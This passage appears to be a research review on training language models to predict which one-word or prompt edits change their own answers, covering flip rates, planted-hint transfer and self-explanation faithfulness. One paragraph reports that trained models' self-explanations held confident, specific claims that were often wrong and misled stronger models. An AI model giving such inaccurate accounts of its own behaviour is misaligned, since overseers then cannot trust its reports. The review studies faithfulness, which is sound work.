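The most consistent effect of training was that the models followed the rules more often, in at least 84% of cases compared with at most 22% before. This is why the number of valid edits per 100 requests rose sharply even on SNLI, where the 13B model's flip rate fell. The last column matters most to someone who wants a one-word edit that works, but it understates what the untrained models could do, because some of the edits that broke the rules may have flipped the answer by changing two or three words.

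The flip rates are also harder to compare because the model kept to one word more often after training. The 13B model's flip rate on tweets was 30.3% before training, measured on 1,072 tweets, and 59.5% after, measured on 4,516. If the untrained model kept to one word mainly when a single word obviously carried the sentiment, its tweets were easier to flip and the real gain is larger than it looks. Its tweets could also have been harder to flip, which would make the real gain smaller. Comparing the two versions only on tweets where both made a usable edit would have settled this.

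Training on labels raised accuracy to about 90% on every task, but the model's edits changed its answer less often in five of the six cases. This may be because a more accurate classifier relies less on single words, so changing one is less likely to flip its answer.

### A flip rate above that of the examples

After training, the 13B model's edits flipped its answer on 59.5% of tweets, although only 44% of the examples it learned from worked. It may have learned the general pattern (replace the emotional word with its opposite) and applied it better than the procedure that built the examples.

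But the training may also have made the model's answers easier to flip. It saw thousands of texts in which one word was supposed to decide the label, and it may have started to classify texts by single words. Its accuracy on tweets rose from 71% to 80%, so it must have changed its answer on at least 8% of them. On SNLI, its accuracy fell from 81% to 70%. The researchers say classification performance did not change significantly, which seems too generous for a drop of more than 11 points.

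Testing the trained model's edits on the untrained model could distinguish between the two explanations. If the edits flipped the untrained model's answers about as often as they flip the trained model's, the edits themselves must have improved.

### Longer edits, new tasks and other explanations

The researchers also removed the one-word limit for tweets and asked the models to change "all and only the words necessary". After training, the 7B model's flip rate fell slightly, from 24.6% to 23.1%, while the 13B model's rose from 34.5% to 49.7%.

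The trained 13B model did about ten points worse without the limit than under it, even though it could still choose to change just one word. A model that could recognise its own best edit should have done at least as well, though the prompt and the set of usable edits were also different. When the researchers grouped the edits by the number of words changed, from one to five, they found no consistent improvement across the groups. Some of the rise to 49.7% may therefore come from a change in how many words the model edited.

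Models trained to edit one kind of text also had trouble with the other two. However, when the researchers trained a version of the 13B model only to name the most important word in a tweet, its one-word edits to tweets flipped its answer more often than the untrained model's did. This comparison is fairer than the main one in one respect, because the number of usable edits barely changed (1,072 before training and 1,069 after). The models in the food recall experiment often found the right word but replaced it badly, while for Tulu-2, finding the word seems to have been part of the problem.

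Some of what the models learned may not be specific to their own behavior, since the valid edits from this version most often deleted a word or added a plainly positive or negative one, such as "happy", "hate", "good" or "bad". The researchers could have tested this by training the 13B model on edits built from the 7B model's answers. If that had worked equally well, the benefit would have come from learning what usually flips a classifier.

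### Judging edits to real conversations

Karvonen and colleagues trained models to judge edits. Earlier researchers had mostly used planted hints, where only one thing needs removing and its role is obvious. Gains in that setting may not extend far beyond it. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, improved predictions made from a model's written reasoning by 35 points for planted hints but by only 2 points for more general changes to the question.

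Karvonen's team instead looked for surprising behaviour in a model's replies, mostly to real user prompts. A second model edited the prompt in several ways to find out what caused the behaviour, and sampled new replies after each edit. In one case, Gemma 3 27B had to explain code containing a function called randomNum(max, min). It gave the wrong range for the function's output in 26 of 30 replies. When the second model renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30.

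The researchers turned each experiment into a claim that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They labelled the claim true only if the edit had changed the rate by at least 50 points, and false only if it had changed the rate by at most 15. They left out experiments with changes in between, so that chance variation between samples would rarely produce a wrong label.

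Qwen3-8B was trained on 36,824 claims about its own replies, and Qwen3.5-397B on 40,368. Half of the claims in each set were true. Each model saw its original conversation, then a claim, and had to answer yes or no. Claude Opus 4.6 had run the experiments on Qwen3-8B. Qwen3.5-397B had investigated itself, so its gains can't come from a more capable investigator.

On new conversations, both models judged claims much better than before training. The score is the chance that a model ranks a random true claim above a random false one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Both trained models came within 0.03 of the score of Claude Opus 4.8, which had read the same conversations but was not trained on either model's behaviour. This also held for prompts from an automated testing tool that was not a source of training data.

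### Transfer to planted hints

After training, the researchers repeated their test with planted hints, which the training had not included. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, calculated from the error rates in the paper. Guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Kind of prompt | Untrained | Trained | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Disputes | 50 | 86.5 | 77.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | Multiple choice | 50 | 65 | 82.5 |
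| Qwen3.5-397B | Disputes | 50 | 55.5 | 64.5 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Multiple choice | 59 | 72 | 79.5 |

The training reduced the small model's bias towards yes and the large model's bias towards no, but did not remove either. On multiple-choice questions, Qwen3-8B still wrongly predicted that its answer would change in 53% of the cases where the hint had made little or no difference. On disputes, Qwen3.5-397B identified only 11% of the cases where the hint had mattered. Its scores ranked the cases better than its yes-or-no answers suggest, so a different cut-off for saying yes would have improved those answers.

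This is still the clearest evidence that models can learn to judge edits in a way that carries over to a new setting, but the test covers only one kind of edit, removing a hint.

### Detecting which insertions matter

Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, found weaker transfer. They inserted a single word or an opinion into a question and trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B to say whether the insertion had changed their own answer. For example, adding "secretly" to a question about why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report could change the answer from "to be helpful" to "to take credit". The opinions were statements such as "My teacher believes the answer is A".

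Half of the insertions in the data had changed the model's answer. For Qwen3-8B on new questions from the training datasets, the correlation between the model's yes-or-no predictions and whether the insertion changed the answer rose from 0.24 to 0.55 for single words and from about −0.05 to 0.59 for opinions. If the model says yes half the time, a correlation of 0.55 means that about 78% of its predictions are right.

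On two other question datasets, the trained model's correlations were only 0.12 for single words, no better than before training, and 0.13 for opinions. A version trained on single words also did poorly on opinions (0.11).

The results for Llama are unclear. In the paper's table, the version trained on single words does better on opinions (0.62) than on single words (0.11), and the version trained on opinions does better on single words (0.67) than on opinions (0.27). These rows are probably swapped, since the researchers write that the skill did not transfer between kinds of insertion. The correlations they give in the text for detecting opinions also match the results of a separate experiment, in which they rewarded models for mentioning influential insertions in their explanations.

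Another problem is that Cheah and colleagues took the labels from the untrained model and did not update them. Training may have changed the model's answers, in which case a high score partly shows that the model can describe how it behaved before training.

### Knowledge that another model can learn

A model could improve at judging edits without learning to introspect, either by learning which edits usually change a model's answer or by learning, as an outside observer would, how the model in its training data tends to respond.

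Karvonen and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B. They trained one copy of each model on 23,944 claims about itself and another copy on the same number of claims about the other model. If a model has information about itself that outsiders lack, it should learn to predict itself better than another model does from the same examples. Neither Qwen nor Llama learned to predict itself better than the other model did.

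The gains in that experiment therefore don't require any special self-knowledge. Both students learned from examples of the same model, so the comparison can't show whether they learned about language models in general or about that one in particular. Training a model only on claims about another model, then testing it on claims about itself, would help separate the two. Cheah and colleagues didn't compare models, so their gains could come from either kind of learning. A careful reader who knew nothing about Qwen could also guess that "secretly" matters more than most adverbs.

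The evidence from planted hints is more favourable to self-knowledge. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports that after training to predict the effect of a hint, Qwen3-8B explained itself better than other models explained it. Karvonen and colleagues are unsure why their result differs. They suggest that a model's advantage in explaining itself may be fragile, or may take more examples to appear when the edits are more varied.

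In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to say how its answer would change if a cue were removed. They used labels from the model before this training and penalised changes to its ordinary answers, but the answers still shifted slightly. On new questions where the model's behaviour before and after training differed, its explanations matched its behaviour after training 79% of the time for hints in multiple-choice questions, 82% for disputes, and 63% for refusals of a request.

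With the penalty, the model's explanations fitted its new behaviour better than its old behaviour. This suggests that its predictions drew on how it now answers, because the explanations of a model that had only memorised the pattern in its training labels should have fitted the old behaviour better. Without the penalty, the explanations did fit the old behaviour better. Karvonen and colleagues also tried a similar penalty, which kept their model's behaviour stable but did not improve its judgements.

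### From judging an edit to proposing one

Training a model to judge edits may not make it better at proposing them. In Cheah's experiment, models that had learned to detect when an inserted word had influenced a decision still failed to mention the word when asked to explain the decision, and often wrote that it had had no effect.

In a second experiment, Karvonen and colleagues came closer to training models to propose edits. They taught models to name the causes of their behaviour and to give an edit that demonstrates each cause. In tests with planted hints, Qwen3.5-397B got better at saying whether the hint had caused its answer (from 59% to 68% correct), but Qwen3-8B did not improve. The researchers also had other models use the explanations to predict the effects of edits. The explanations helped weak models but misled strong ones, because they contained confident, specific claims that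 were often wrong. The paper does not report a flip rate for the proposed edits.

Even a model that predicts fairly well whether an edit will work would struggle to find the smallest one by prediction alone, because it would have to get several predictions right. In the earlier house example, a search in order of size reached the smallest valid edit on its eighth test. If a model replaced each test with a prediction that was right 78% of the time, and its mistakes were independent, it would get all eight right only 14% of the time. At 90% accuracy, this rises to 43%. Bisection needs only five predictions, so the chance of getting them all right would be 29% at 78% accuracy and 59% at 90%.

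Predictions are also likely to be less accurate close to the boundary, where accuracy matters most for finding the smallest edit. Karvonen's data may include few such cases, because the researchers excluded edits that moved the behaviour by 30 or 40 points, and an edit that only just reaches the boundary could easily move it by that much.

None of these experiments trained a model to choose the smallest valid edit from edits of different sizes. Doi and colleagues came closest, but they fixed the size in advance. The tables that Mayne and colleagues built would provide exact training examples, because they contain the closest valid edit for every record. Researchers could train a model on income and house prices and test it on heart disease. Training might move the boundary between the model's answers, so they would need to map those answers again afterwards. They would also need to train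 a second model on the same examples to see whether it proposed equally good edits for the first model.
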